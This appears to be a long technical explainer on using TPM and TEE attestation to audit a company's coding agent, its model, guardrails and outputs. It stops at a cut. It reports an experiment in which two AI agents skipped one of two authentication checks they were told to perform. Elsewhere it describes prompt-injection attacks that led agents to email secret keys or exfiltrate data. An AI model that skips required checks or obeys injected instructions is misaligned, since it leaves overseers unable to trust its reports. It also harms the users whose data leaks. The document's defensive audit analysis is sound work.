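The guardrail control is the most useful one for the coding agent. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping guardrails in files separate from the agent's program. If the company writes them into the program, only the container image's hash covers them, and that hash changes with every release. An auditor could not tell from a new hash whether the company had fixed a spelling mistake or removed a command from the forbidden list. Even with separate files, the auditor has to read the agent's code to confirm that it applies the rules it loads.

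The framework also limits who can set reference values. The platform's vendor supplies the values for the kernel and monitoring tools, and a tenant can't override them, so a company administrator can't approve a modified kernel. But the company still supplies the values for its own containers, so it can approve a weaker guardrail file unless the auditor controls those values.

None of the seven controls is specific to tools. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that covers tools. Before each new request reaches the agent's model, a monitor compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt with recorded values, and refuses the request if any differs. The check runs in a simulation, where one process makes the comparisons and produces no signed report. According to the paper, a signature would add nothing there because no separate, untrusted party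 produces the measurement. In an audit, the company is such a party, so the monitor would have to be part of the measured software.

Hashing a tool also works only if the tool runs on the attested machine. When the coding agent calls a search service or a package registry, a hash of the calling code doesn't identify the software that answers.

### Does decrypting the weights replace hashing them?

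Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, and Spina and colleagues consider hashing them at boot too slow. They propose storing the weights with authenticated encryption and checking their integrity during decryption. A key server would release the decryption key only after the machine passed attestation. According to their draft, this gives "equivalent integrity assurance".

Authenticated encryption produces an encrypted file and a short tag. The machine recalculates the tag with the secret key and rejects the file if the two tags differ. For AES-GCM, the most common method, *COD-ssi* (2026) states that nobody without the key can produce a new file and tag that pass, as long as the software never encrypts two files with the same key and nonce. The claim of equivalence therefore holds against a cloud provider or an intruder who can reach the storage but not the key.

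Authenticated decryption can't detect a substituted model if the company being audited has the key. Suppose the company encrypts the model it named to the auditor, then encrypts a cheaper model with the same key. Both decrypt without an error, although their SHA-256 hashes differ. *Modelstamp* (2026), which proposes checks on model files before a program opens them, distinguishes three properties: whether a file matches a recorded hash, whether somebody with a shared secret vouched for it, and who published it. An auditor checking for a substituted model needs to establish the first, but authenticated decryption establishes the second.

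Recording the tag as evidence wouldn't solve this, because AES-GCM calculates its 128-bit tag with a polynomial, and anyone who knows the key can solve for a block of data that gives a different file the same tag. The draft recommends recording a digest after decryption. If that digest is a SHA-256 hash of the weights, calculated by measured software, it identifies the model, but calculating it requires the hashing that the method was supposed to avoid.

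Hashing the weights may not be much of an obstacle anyway. At an assumed 2 gigabytes a second, hashing 100 gigabytes takes 50 seconds, and the server may then run for weeks. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), software in a TEE hashes the weights once at startup and uses the result in every later attestation. The designs in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) and *Sentry* (2025) hash many blocks of the weights in parallel on the GPU and combine the results into one value. A dm-verity disk, as on Host B, spreads the hashing over later reads.

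Encryption could identify the model if someone other than the company controlled the key. The auditor or the model's publisher would encrypt the approved weights with a key used for nothing else. An independent key server would release that key only to measured software that loads only those weights and never gives the key to an administrator.

None of this helps if the company's agent calls another firm's model over the internet, because Host A and Host B never hold the weights. The auditor then needs evidence from the firm that runs the model.

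### Proof-of-Guardrail

A company may be willing to publish its guardrail but not its agent. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, designed a system for this case, in which users suspect that a developer advertises a guardrail and doesn't run it. They tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro Enclave:

1. The developer puts the guardrail and an open-source wrapper program into the enclave image, which AWS's hypervisor measures.
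2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. The agent can reach its language model only through the wrapper, so the guardrail can inspect each input, tool call and output.
4. The wrapper hashes the user's input together with the response and requests an attestation document containing that hash.
5. The user checks AWS's signature, compares the measurement with their own build of the wrapper, and recalculates the hash.

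The user never sees the agent's prompts. In tests, verification failed every time the researchers modified the guardrail's code (10 attempts), a byte of the attestation document (100) or the response (100). These results confirm that the signatures and hashes work as expected, but the tests didn't include an attack by the agent inside the enclave.

| Step | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Increase |
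|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Response to a chat message | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Response to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

The paper gives an average increase of 34%. Response times varied widely between requests, so these percentages are rough. Producing an attestation document took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with about 1 cent for a typical server that could run the agent without an enclave. It cost 18.5 times as much mainly because the whole enclave has to fit in memory. A company with paying customers could easily afford the difference.

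Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. A guardrail makes mistakes even when it runs correctly. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and write an agent that gets around it. A flaw in the wrapper could also let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. They suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts from the developer, not executable code.

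That restriction is awkward for a coding agent, which has to run code. The company could run the agent's commands on a separate machine and return only the results to the enclave.

The set-up also did not measure two models, because both ran on outside services. The agent used GPT-5.1, and the safety check used Llama Guard. The measurement covered the code that called Llama Guard but not Llama Guard itself. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can verify which service it has reached, but they leave the user to decide whether to trust that service.

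The public demonstration, a Telegram chatbot, was weaker than the full design because it hashed only the response, not the user's question. A developer could take an approved "yes" from one conversation and present it, with its valid attestation document, as the answer to a different question. Users also had to ask for the proof, so a company could send only those requests through the enclave. To prevent this, an auditor should ask for a document with every response.

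### Omega's separate measurements

Proof-of-Guardrail leaves the agent unmeasured to keep it private. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, instead measure each part. Their system, Omega, runs many agents in one SEV-SNP confidential VM with a confidential GPU. A small monitor with a vTPM runs at the most privileged level, the software that manages the agents runs below it, and the agents run at the least privileged level.

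AMD's report covers the monitor, and the vTPM records the management software as it starts. That software then hashes each model, adapter (a small set of extra weights that customises a model), agent and policy when it first loads them. For every request, it adds a nonce and hashes of the user's input, the user's policy and the result.

An auditor can therefore tell which part has changed. If the company replaces the model but keeps the same agent program, only the model's hash differs.

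Separate measurements also save time. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while the input and output took about 0.2. Repeating all of these would add nearly 26 seconds to each request. Omega reuses the first three measurements and attests only the input and output each time, which adds about 0.2 seconds. The auditor then relies on Omega's isolation to keep the model and agent unchanged after their first measurement.

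Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype that did not yet have the separate privilege levels or the vTPM's measured startup, so their tests did not cover the chain from AMD's report to the agent. A formal analysis found that a user who verifies a report can trust that a genuine Omega system computed the result, assuming that the hardware's attestation works and the connection to the store of approved components is secure.

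Omega also enforces policies that can limit which tools an agent calls, the arguments it passes and the number of calls, or require the user's approval. The checks run outside the agent, so a manipulated agent can't switch them off. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack in which malicious text tried to make an agent misuse its tools, for example by emailing the user's secret keys to a stranger. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without policies and in none with them, although stopping one kind depended on the user refusing a suspicious request.

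The researchers wrote the policies to match these attacks, so the result shows that the enforcement works, not that a company would think of the right rules. The malicious text also still reduced the agents' accuracy when a policy was in force. The best of the three models made the correct tool call for 99% of ordinary requests, 71% after the researchers added malicious text, and 81% with a policy as well. The smallest model's rates were 76%, 18% and 27%. For an auditor, the main benefit is that the attestation report identifies the policy in force, which they can read and test.

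### Sokolov's signed action record

Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail both put a hash of the output into TEE evidence. Sokolov does this with a TPM. The starting point is an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it, which tools it called and what came of it. Sokolov ties this record to a measurement of the platform:

1. Software extends PCR 3 with a value that represents the model.
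2. The verifier sends a nonce.
3. Software on the machine combines the nonce with a hash of the recorded outcome and puts the result in the quote's extra data field.
4. The TPM signs the quote, which covers both that field and the registers.
5. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares the registers with their reference values.

Sokolov ran four cases.

| What Sokolov changed | Result |
|---|---|
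| Nothing: expected registers and a new nonce | "Attested" |
| The value representing the model | "Contested": the signature is valid, but PCR 3 is wrong |
| The nonce: an old quote answers a new challenge | "Expired" |
| The recorded outcome, presented with a genuine quote | Rejected, because the hash no longer matches |

The second case is the most useful to an auditor because the company's record would look complete and properly authorised, and only the TPM's evidence would show that a different model was loaded.

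Sokolov presents the experiment as a test of the protocol, not as a guarantee rooted in hardware. The TPM was a program called swtpm running on the developer's workstation, where anyone who controlled the machine could copy its signing key. The value in PCR 3 was a placeholder rather than the hash of a real model, and the action record was also artificial. The verifier checked signatures, nonces and registers but had no manufacturer's certificate to check. The experiment tested only one way for evidence to expire.

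A physical TPM would protect the signing key, but it would still sign whatever extra data it receives. An administrator on Host A could write a false action record, hash it with the auditor's nonce and obtain a genuine quote. Sokolov's fourth case detects a record replaced after the TPM has signed, but not one that was false from the beginning. To rule that out, the auditor needs evidence that only approved software could request the quote. The value in PCR 3 has the same weakness, as does the value in any register that software extends. A real server would also need to use a different register, since firmware uses PCR 3 for driver settings.

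TEE evidence needs the same support, because an administrator inside Host B can fill in report data. A sealed image provides this support more easily, since the measurement covers the only program that can write the record.

### What binding an output proves when the output is random

A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to them, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Binding a hash of the output to a quote or report still works, because the hash covers the text that was actually produced. Sokolov explains that this binding connects a particular outcome to a particular state of the platform.

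Randomness also prevents an auditor from checking a response by running the approved weights on the recorded input and comparing the outputs, because the same weights can produce different outputs. To allow this check, the company would have to record the generation settings and the exact state of the random number generator when the response began. Even that may not be enough, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and a tiny difference can change which word comes next. The auditor would therefore also need the same hardware and software, set to calculate in a fixed order.

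Binding also doesn't show how many times the company ran the agent. Suppose the agent writes insecure code in 3 out of 10 attempts. If the company runs it five times and keeps the best result, the chance of at least one secure result is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%. The evidence for that result is valid, but a customer who runs the agent once faces a 30% risk of insecure code. An auditor can guard against this by having the measured software number every run and asking about any missing numbers.

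The hash should also cover the context needed to interpret the output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* binds the model, inputs and system prompt to each output. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a similar bundle for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. It contains hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text given to the model, the measurement of the model and its scoring rules, a timestamp and the result. An applicant who appeals could have an auditor confirm that the agency used the declared rules and didn't shorten the application before scoring it. For the coding agent, a comparable record would identify the version of the customer's code, the request, the system prompt, the model and the resulting change.

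### Authorisation, prompt injection and good behaviour

The action record in Sokolov's design has a separate verdict for authorisation, which can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. This verdict and the three possible platform verdicts give nine combinations. The experiment varied only the platform, because the authorisation verdict depends on the record and the company's rules and needs no hardware. An agent that passes attestation can still delete a database without authorisation.

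*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a classification of machine identities, similarly says it is not enough to know that an agent runs on verified hardware, and calls for evidence of what the agent is permitted to do. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes one way to produce such evidence. The agent cannot carry out sensitive actions itself. To deploy new code, for example, it would have to collect a signed statement from the testing system that the tests passed and another from a reviewer who approved the change. It would then submit both to a central service, which acts only if the statements satisfy its policy. The agent can't forge the statements because it doesn't have the signing keys. Hardware attestation could help by identifying the software that runs the central service, but the permission itself comes from the signed statements.

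Spina and colleagues say that infrastructure attestation can't detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Bicakci's design searches grant applications for hidden instructions and records what it finds, but the search runs outside the TEE, so the attestation doesn't show that the search worked properly. An auditor with the original file could repeat the cleaning step and compare the hashes to confirm what the model read, but this wouldn't show that the model ignored an attacker's instructions.

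As Bicakci writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." *AI Identity* notes that a TEE faithfully runs whatever code it receives, and that neither attestation nor an audit trail can verify that an agent's purpose was legitimate. Attestation can still make behavioural tests more useful. If an auditor tests the agent thoroughly and records the hashes of its program, model, prompt and guardrails, later attestation can show that customers are getting the combination that was tested.

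### Behavioural attestation on supercomputers

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, proposed attesting what an agent does as well as what it is. They focus on shared supercomputers, where an agent has its user's full permissions and may read files that other people have written. An attacker can hide instructions in one of those files. Following them, the agent steals data with valid credentials and sends it out over its normal encrypted connection to a language model, which the security systems allow.

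The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile for its task, listing the files it may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and how much data it may send. On each machine, a monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel, to record the agent's file, network and program activity. Every second, the monitor signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier. If the agent has broken a rule, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its access to files, or suspend or stop its job. The verifier also compares agents with each other, because one agent might leave stolen data in a shared folder for another to send out.

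On a real machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. The median detection delay was about half a second, because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS caught only three of the four attacks when it ran without an optional list of known malicious phrases.

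Typically, 50 to 519 bytes left the machine before AEGIS detected the transfer. That is a tiny part of a scientific dataset but more than enough for a password, so a company whose agent handles secrets would still need to block forbidden connections outright. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the profile. They allow a language model to write a profile from a task description, but recommend human review where security matters. They also assume that the kernel and the monitor are trustworthy, and their design doesn't use a TPM or TEE to let an outsider check this. That assumption is reasonable for a supercomputer centre monitoring its users' agents on its own machines, but not for an auditor of the coding agent, because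 the company controls the kernel on Host A and could make the monitor sign false summaries.

Either kind of hardware evidence could help fill that gap. On Host A, the boot log and the IMA log could identify the kernel and the monitor, and on Host B, a measured image could contain both. The auditor would then have better reason to believe a summary showing that the agent stayed within its profile. But a coding agent can insert a security hole into a file it is allowed to edit without breaking any of the profile's rules, so someone still has to review the code.

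## Can an auditor accept one kind of evidence in place of the other?

Suppose the auditor's checklist requires "hardware attestation of production servers", and the company has been sending TPM quotes from Host A. The company then moves its coding agent to Host B and sends AMD attestation reports instead. A hardware-protected key signs both kinds of evidence, so the checklist item looks complete before and after the move.

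The auditor should accept the AMD reports in place of Host A's evidence only if they support the same claim, against the same adversary, over the same period. They could fail on all three counts. They may identify only the virtual firmware, whereas Host A's evidence identified the kernel and the files loaded after it. They show that the agent's memory is protected from the cloud provider, but the auditor doubts the company. And a report signed on Friday may describe a launch on Monday, with no record of which programs loaded in between.

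An auditor can also sometimes accept one kind of evidence in place of the other, but not the reverse. If the guardrail file is built into an enclave's image, the enclave's attestation can replace Host A's log as evidence about that file. The log can't replace the attestation, because it may list two versions of the file without showing which one is in use.

### Eight claims, four arrangements

The table below applies this test to the claims in the company's statement. The adversary is the company, except in the row on the host operator. The table assumes that the machines have current security fixes and that the reference values are correct. The arrangements are:

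- Host A, with an IMA policy that covers the agent's container, guardrail file and model weights.
- Host B with SEV-SNP, where the launch measurement covers only the virtual firmware.
- An enclave whose image contains the agent program and guardrail file, with no way for an administrator to log in or load replacements.
- A rented confidential VM with a vTPM that AMD's or Intel's report covers, and the same IMA policy as Host A.

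| Claim | Physical TPM with IMA | Raw confidential-VM report | Sealed enclave | Confidential VM with hardware-bound vTPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine hardware | TPM yes, server only with separate proof | Processor yes, but perhaps not the one serving customers | Yes | Processor yes, but perhaps not the one serving customers |
| Boot chain | Yes, if nobody tampers with the TPM's wiring | Virtual firmware only | Yes | Yes |
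| Agent code | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Model | Partly | No | Only if the weights are in the image | Partly |
| Guardrail configuration | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| No later tampering | New files, but not memory | No | Yes, barring a flaw in the image | New files, but not memory |
| Protection from the host operator | No | Yes | Depends on the enclave | Yes |
| Link to a particular output | No, an administrator can supply the hash | No, an administrator can supply the hash | Yes | Only if measured software controls who supplies the hash |

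The raw report is a poor replacement for Host A's evidence because it contains almost no information about the agent. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation for confidential VMs. The first covers the processor, the second covers the firmware, and the fourth extends to language runtimes and applications. On this scale, a report whose measurement ends at the virtual firmware reaches the second level, but every claim about the coding agent requires the fourth.

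Host A's "yes" for the boot chain depends on the TPM's wiring, which the company has physical access to. A quote can't prove that the wiring is intact, but an inspection can help. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that part of a machine's trustworthiness always comes from work that can't be automated, such as design reviews, factory audits and physical security.

The word "partly" in the rows on code, model and guardrails means that IMA shows which files the machine loaded, but not which of them is in use. The enclave avoids this problem because its image contains only one guardrail file. *Who Governs the Machine?* suggests also fixing an agent's tools when it starts, so that the initial measurement covers them, but calls this a speculative extension. This approach would suit a coding agent with a fixed set of commands better than one that installs new tools as it works.

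If a large model runs on a GPU outside the enclave, the enclave's measurement doesn't cover the model's weights, while Host A's IMA log can list their hash. A company that moved its agent from Host A to such an enclave would give its auditor better evidence about the guardrails but worse evidence about the model. The auditor could accept the enclave's evidence for the guardrails but would need other evidence for the model.

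Protection from the host operator depends on who supplies the isolation. An SGX enclave blocks access by the operator, whereas a Nitro Enclave blocks access by the company's administrators but not by AWS. The company operates Host A, and a TPM doesn't protect the agent's memory from the company.

The fourth arrangement comes closest to a full replacement for Host A. It produces the same kinds of quote and log and adds memory protection that Host A lacks. An auditor loses the count of restarts if the vTPM is ephemeral, but this matters only if the claim covers a period that includes a restart. The substitution also requires the provider to deny the company physical access to the server. If the company ran the same confidential VM in its own building, it could attack the hardware, and the report that the vTPM depends on would be weak evidence too.

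### Is a TEE report always stronger?

*Who Governs the Machine?* describes SEV-SNP, TDX and Arm's equivalent as enabling attestation of "the entire virtual machine environment, including the agent runtime, model weights". It recommends TEEs for the riskiest agents, such as those with access to sensitive data. This is sensible advice for protecting the data, but using it as a rule about evidence can leave an auditor with weaker evidence, because a TEE can isolate a whole VM while its launch measurement covers only a small part of it.

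If the company follows the advice and moves its agent from Host A to a raw SEV-SNP machine, the move stops the cloud provider from reading the agent's memory. But the auditor can no longer tell which kernel started or whether any unapproved file ran. The company could remove the guardrails without changing any field that the auditor checks.

A TEE report is stronger than TPM evidence when the measured image contains the software in question and blocks administrator access. Only a TEE report supports a claim that the software is protected from the host operator, even if the TPM's logs are complete.

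### Will any hardware-signed measurement do?

SGX hardware itself measures the code, whereas a TPM signs whatever hashes other software sends it. An auditor who accepts any hardware signature as good enough overlooks this difference. *Who Governs the Machine?* encourages that mistake by grouping the TPM with SGX as one tradition in which a computer proves that it runs specific, unmodified code.

An auditor who required only a hardware signature would accept some useless evidence. The company could send a TPM quote that doesn't cover the bootloader, an AMD report that doesn't cover the kernel, or a GPU report that doesn't cover the model, all with valid hardware signatures.

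The same rule would exclude some useful evidence. An auditor who wants to know which kernel the company started on an SEV-SNP machine at Google needs the quote from the software vTPM that Google Cloud manages. The company can't alter that vTPM, so the quote is reasonable evidence in an audit of the company, though it would be much weaker in an audit of Google.

Hardware evidence can also be missing through no fault of the company. All the VMs on a server share one AMD Secure Processor, and Google Cloud warns that the host can limit a VM's access to it. If Host B's reports stop for an hour, this may be the reason, but the auditor still has no evidence for that hour and shouldn't count it as a pass.

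### MITRE's three layers of evidence

Auditors can describe these differences using the framework by Spina and colleagues at MITRE, which sorts evidence into layers, with a separate question for each layer.

| Layer | Question | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is the workload in a genuine TEE with known-good firmware? | Pass or fail |
| Image | Is the loaded software what the baseline specifies? | Pass or fail |
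| Run time | Is the software behaving as expected, and is the kernel intact? | Pass, alert or fail |

If any active layer fails, the overall verdict is a failure. A layer the operator has not switched on counts as "not applicable" and does not affect the verdict. The framework defines three profiles: "Hardware" uses only the first layer, "Workload" uses two and "Full" uses all three. A raw report from Host B could therefore earn an overall pass under the Hardware profile even if nobody had checked the agent. Operators must disclose which layers are active, and an auditor needs that disclosure to interpret the verdict.

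Spina and colleagues wrote the framework for TEEs, so applying it to Host A is an inference. Host A would fail the first layer because it has no TEE. But its IMA log is the kind of evidence the second layer requires, and IMA entries for programs loaded after startup also count towards the third. In the framework, the two kinds of evidence are complementary because a TEE isolates the machine and measurements like Host A's identify what is running inside it.

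### Who stands between the chip and the auditor

Spina and colleagues also classify evidence by whom the recipient has to trust. They define three types of trust anchor:

- Silicon-rooted evidence has a certificate chain that leads straight to the hardware maker's root, with no online service in between.
- Provider-mediated evidence passes through a cloud provider's credential or checking service.
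- Vendor-service-mediated evidence passes through a checking service that the hardware maker runs.

MITRE's *Annex B Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) applies these types to categories of cloud service but deliberately names no products, so most of the placements below are inferences from the definitions.

| Evidence | Closest type | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AMD report signed with the chip's own key | Silicon-rooted | MITRE's example |
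| AMD report signed with a key that AMD issued to AWS | Between silicon-rooted and provider-mediated | Inference |
| AWS attestation document from a Nitro Enclave | Provider-mediated | Inference |
| Quote from Google's vTPM | Provider-mediated | Inference |
| Token from Google Cloud Attestation, Google's checking service | Provider-mediated | Inference |
| Azure vTPM quote traced to AMD's or Intel's report | Silicon-rooted | Inference |
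| Token from NVIDIA's attestation service | Vendor-service-mediated | Inference |
| Host A's quote, with a key the auditor enrolled | Silicon-rooted | Inference |

The types are descriptions, and Spina and colleagues say that silicon-rooted evidence isn't always better. The Azure row shows why. The certificates lead to AMD or Intel, but the quote comes from Microsoft's software, so the auditor still has to trust or examine that software.

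A recipient declares which types of evidence it accepts, which the framework calls its provider trust stance. A "Provider-Inclusive" recipient accepts all three types, a "Provider-Limited" one is selective, and a "Provider-Independent" one accepts only silicon-rooted evidence. By default, a company renting VMs is Provider-Inclusive because it chose its provider, while an end user, who didn't choose the provider, is Provider-Independent.

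Under the strictest stance, an auditor accepts only silicon-rooted evidence, which removes the checking service from the chain. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) describes how a compromised or coerced service could issue a valid-looking token for the wrong machine or pass evidence that it should have rejected.

However, a strict recipient may get a verdict that ignores the device running the model. MITRE reports that no cloud provider's managed service yet offers a silicon-rooted path for GPUs, so a Provider-Independent recipient has to treat evidence from a GPU vendor's service as "not applicable". Google Cloud documents a tool that might help. It saves a GPU's evidence to a file, which a verifier can check later with the original nonce. An auditor could run that check on their own computer instead of relying on a result from the company's VM.

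### The company is missing from MITRE's list of suspects

None of the stances addresses the auditor's main worry, which is the company being audited. MITRE classes verification that a cloud customer runs for itself as silicon-rooted, so it is acceptable even under the strictest stance. That makes sense when the customer wants to check the cloud provider, but when the customer is the company being audited, it would let the company check its own evidence.

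MITRE's threat model includes a malicious insider who has valid credentials and breaks the organisation's rules. But it assumes that the organisation's own policy is the "source of truth for business logic and application configuration", an assumption that the coding agent's auditor is there to question.

The framework's design makes this harder to notice. It places the program that judges the evidence inside the TEE or beside it, to protect privacy and avoid exporting gigabytes of kernel data. Outsiders receive a signed verdict instead of the raw evidence, and an auditor who has only the verdict can't tell whether the company loosened the rules. Spina and colleagues recommend measuring the program's policy as part of the image layer, since a program with altered rules could sign false passes. The auditor should compare that measurement with a policy they have read, and arrange to receive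 the underlying evidence as well.

A Provider-Inclusive stance is reasonable for most audits of Host B, because the auditor does not suspect the cloud provider. The auditor must then also require that the evidence not pass through any service the company controls, a rule that MITRE's types don't include.

### Do security standards ask for a TPM or a TEE?

MITRE's *Annex A Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026) matches attestation evidence to five sets of security requirements.

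| Requirements | Who uses them | Entries in the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | 13 |
| NIST SP 800-171 | US defence contractors | 13 |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare organisations | 8 |
| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle payment cards | 9 |
| SOC 2 | Cloud and software companies | 8 |

The annex says attestation provides relevant evidence for about 21 of the 110 controls in SP 800-171, but lists only 13. All three drafts of the annexes are informative, so nobody has to follow them to comply with the framework.

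In MITRE's summary, the controls describe results, such as "establish and maintain baseline configurations" and "monitor the system to detect attacks". TPMs and TEEs appear only in MITRE's own column of suitable evidence. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7* gives the explanatory text for the continuous-monitoring control, which calls for checks "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based decisions". That wording is about how often an organisation checks, so an auditor could apply it to either kind of evidence.

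A control's title can be misleading. For example, the "Device Attestation" control in STIG Viewer's *Secure Controls Framework* asks an organisation to verify devices by "centrally-managing the joining of systems to the domain". A company could have a good process for adding computers to its network and still be unable to produce a quote or a report.

Whether an auditor can accept one kind of evidence in place of the other depends on whether it supports the result that the control requires. The table below lists four SP 800-53 controls and the evidence that MITRE lists for them. The last two columns are inferences.

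| Control | Evidence MITRE lists | Host A with IMA | Raw report from Host B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-2, baseline configuration | An approved baseline, container hashes and IMA measurements | Can supply most of it | Supplies none of it |
| SI-7, software and firmware integrity | Boot measurements, file and container hashes, signatures and kernel checks | Lacks the kernel checks | Supplies a firmware measurement |
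| SC-7, boundary protection | TEE memory encryption, limits on outgoing traffic and an attested connection | Can supply the traffic limits | Supplies the memory encryption |
| CA-7, continuous monitoring | New evidence from all layers every 60 seconds | Can supply regular quotes and log entries | Repeats the same launch measurement |

An auditor can't accept Host A's evidence in place of Host B's for boundary protection, or Host B's in place of Host A's for the baseline. A company with both hosts might need to provide different evidence for each host to satisfy the same control.

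MITRE gives all 13 SP 800-53 entries its "Full" coverage rating, meaning the evidence completely satisfies the control's technical requirements. That rating seems generous for change control, because the matching control in SP 800-171 requires a company to track, review, approve and audit changes. An auditor can use hashes and logs to confirm that a change happened, but not that a competent person reviewed it, and the annex excludes approvals by a change board. The annex also states that its mapping doesn't replace a formal audit and that assessors may interpret a control differently.

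According to MITRE, some controls require evidence that is independent of the cloud provider, including some at the High level of FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Only silicon-rooted evidence can satisfy these controls. On Google's cloud, that evidence covers the kernel on TDX machines but not on SEV-SNP ones, so the company's choice of processor could determine whether it meets such a control. MITRE plans a full FedRAMP High mapping but has not published one.

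The five sets do not include the EU's AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, so an auditor working to either one has to use its text to justify accepting the evidence. For the AI Act, the auditor could start with the logging duty in Article 12. *Who Governs the Machine?* also links cryptographic identity, a category that includes hardware attestation, to the cybersecurity duties in Article 15, though this is the paper's own interpretation. *AI Identity* adds that a system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15, so a company may be able to show compliance that way instead.

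### What to archive

An auditor who arrives in June may have to judge evidence from March. MITRE's design includes signed statements that a particular control was satisfied, but they are meant for immediate decisions and expire after roughly one reporting interval. At the default of one report a minute, a server would produce 525,600 of them a year for every control. They are a useful index to the record, but repeating the original check requires the evidence itself.

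| Item to keep | Why a later reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The quote or report, exactly as signed | A summary or screenshot has no signature to check |
| The nonce, who issued it and when | It shows the earliest time at which the device could have signed |
| The boot log and IMA log | The quote contains only a hash of the registers |
| All certificates in the chain | The reviewer may not be able to download them later |
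| The certificates' revocation status on that day | It shows whether the verifier was right to accept the signature |
| The reference values and who supplied them | They give the measurements their meaning |
| The verifier's policy and software version | Another policy could give a different result |

The nonce helps an auditor date a report only if somebody other than the company chose it and recorded the date. Otherwise the company could run approved software for one afternoon in June, invent 92 nonces, and label the resulting reports as daily evidence from March to May. An independent verifier can prevent this by issuing the nonces and keeping its own dated list.

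The Trusted Computing Group notes that the logs can be ordinary files, because replaying them exposes altered measurements. Losing a log is a bigger problem, since nobody can recover a list of files from the hash in a quote.

Certificates are easy to forget because software often fetches them automatically. On SEV-SNP machines, Google Cloud keeps AMD's certificate for the chip on the VM. If the company deletes the VM in April without copying the certificate, a reviewer in June will depend on AMD still being able to supply it.

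An auditor needs to check a signing key's revocation status both as archived at the time of verification and as it stands now. Suppose a verifier accepts evidence in March signed with a key in good standing, and the manufacturer revokes the key in May after learning that someone had extracted it in February. The archived status shows that the verifier made no mistake in March, but the current status shows that the evidence is now doubtful.

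Evidence that must last for years could also become forgeable. Spina and colleagues note that chip makers decide which signature method an attestation report uses, and that until the hardware changes, many reports will keep using methods that a quantum computer could break. In ten years, someone might be able to forge a report that appears to date from 2026. The company could guard against this by recording a hash of each report in an outside log when the report is made, since a later forgery would have no matching entry. The framework already recommends a public log for verdicts, and extending it to the evidence would be a small change.

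The policy matters because it defines what counts as passing. The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes systems that have been verified as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The policy should also be applied by ordinary software rather than by an AI agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two AI agents were told to authenticate each other and, in one run, agreed to skip one of the two checks. If the company lets an agent decide whether evidence is acceptable, the archived policy may not describe what happened.

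The archive should also record gaps in reporting. The framework treats a machine as failed if it has sent nothing for twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes by default. It also recommends letting authorised parties request an extra check at any time, which an auditor could use to test the company without warning.

### What an audit report could say

The wording should match the claim, adversary and period that the evidence supports. For Host A, suppose the auditor matched the TPM to the server on a site visit, approved a single version of the guardrail file and received quotes throughout March. The report could say:

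> From 1 to 31 March, the TPM in this server answered every challenge from the auditor, at ten-minute intervals. Its quotes and boot log are consistent with the firmware, bootloader and kernel versions in Appendix 1. Among the files covered by the kernel's measurement policy, the kernel's log contained none outside the auditor's approved list. Appendix 2 gives that policy and the directories that the verifier ignored. This conclusion assumes that nobody tampered with the TPM's wiring or the running kernel. The evidence does not show that the agent's memory was protected from the company's administrators.

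This avoids the claim that Host A "ran the approved agent", since an administrator could have added that line to the log. The statement about unlisted files is more useful when only one version of the guardrail file is approved, because a looser version would have shown up as unapproved if the policy covered it.

For Host B, the most important verb is "launched". Bicakci uses it carefully, writing that a successful check gives evidence that a system "was launched with the approved software state in a genuine TEE". If Host B's measurement covers only the virtual firmware, even "approved software" is too broad. The auditor could write:

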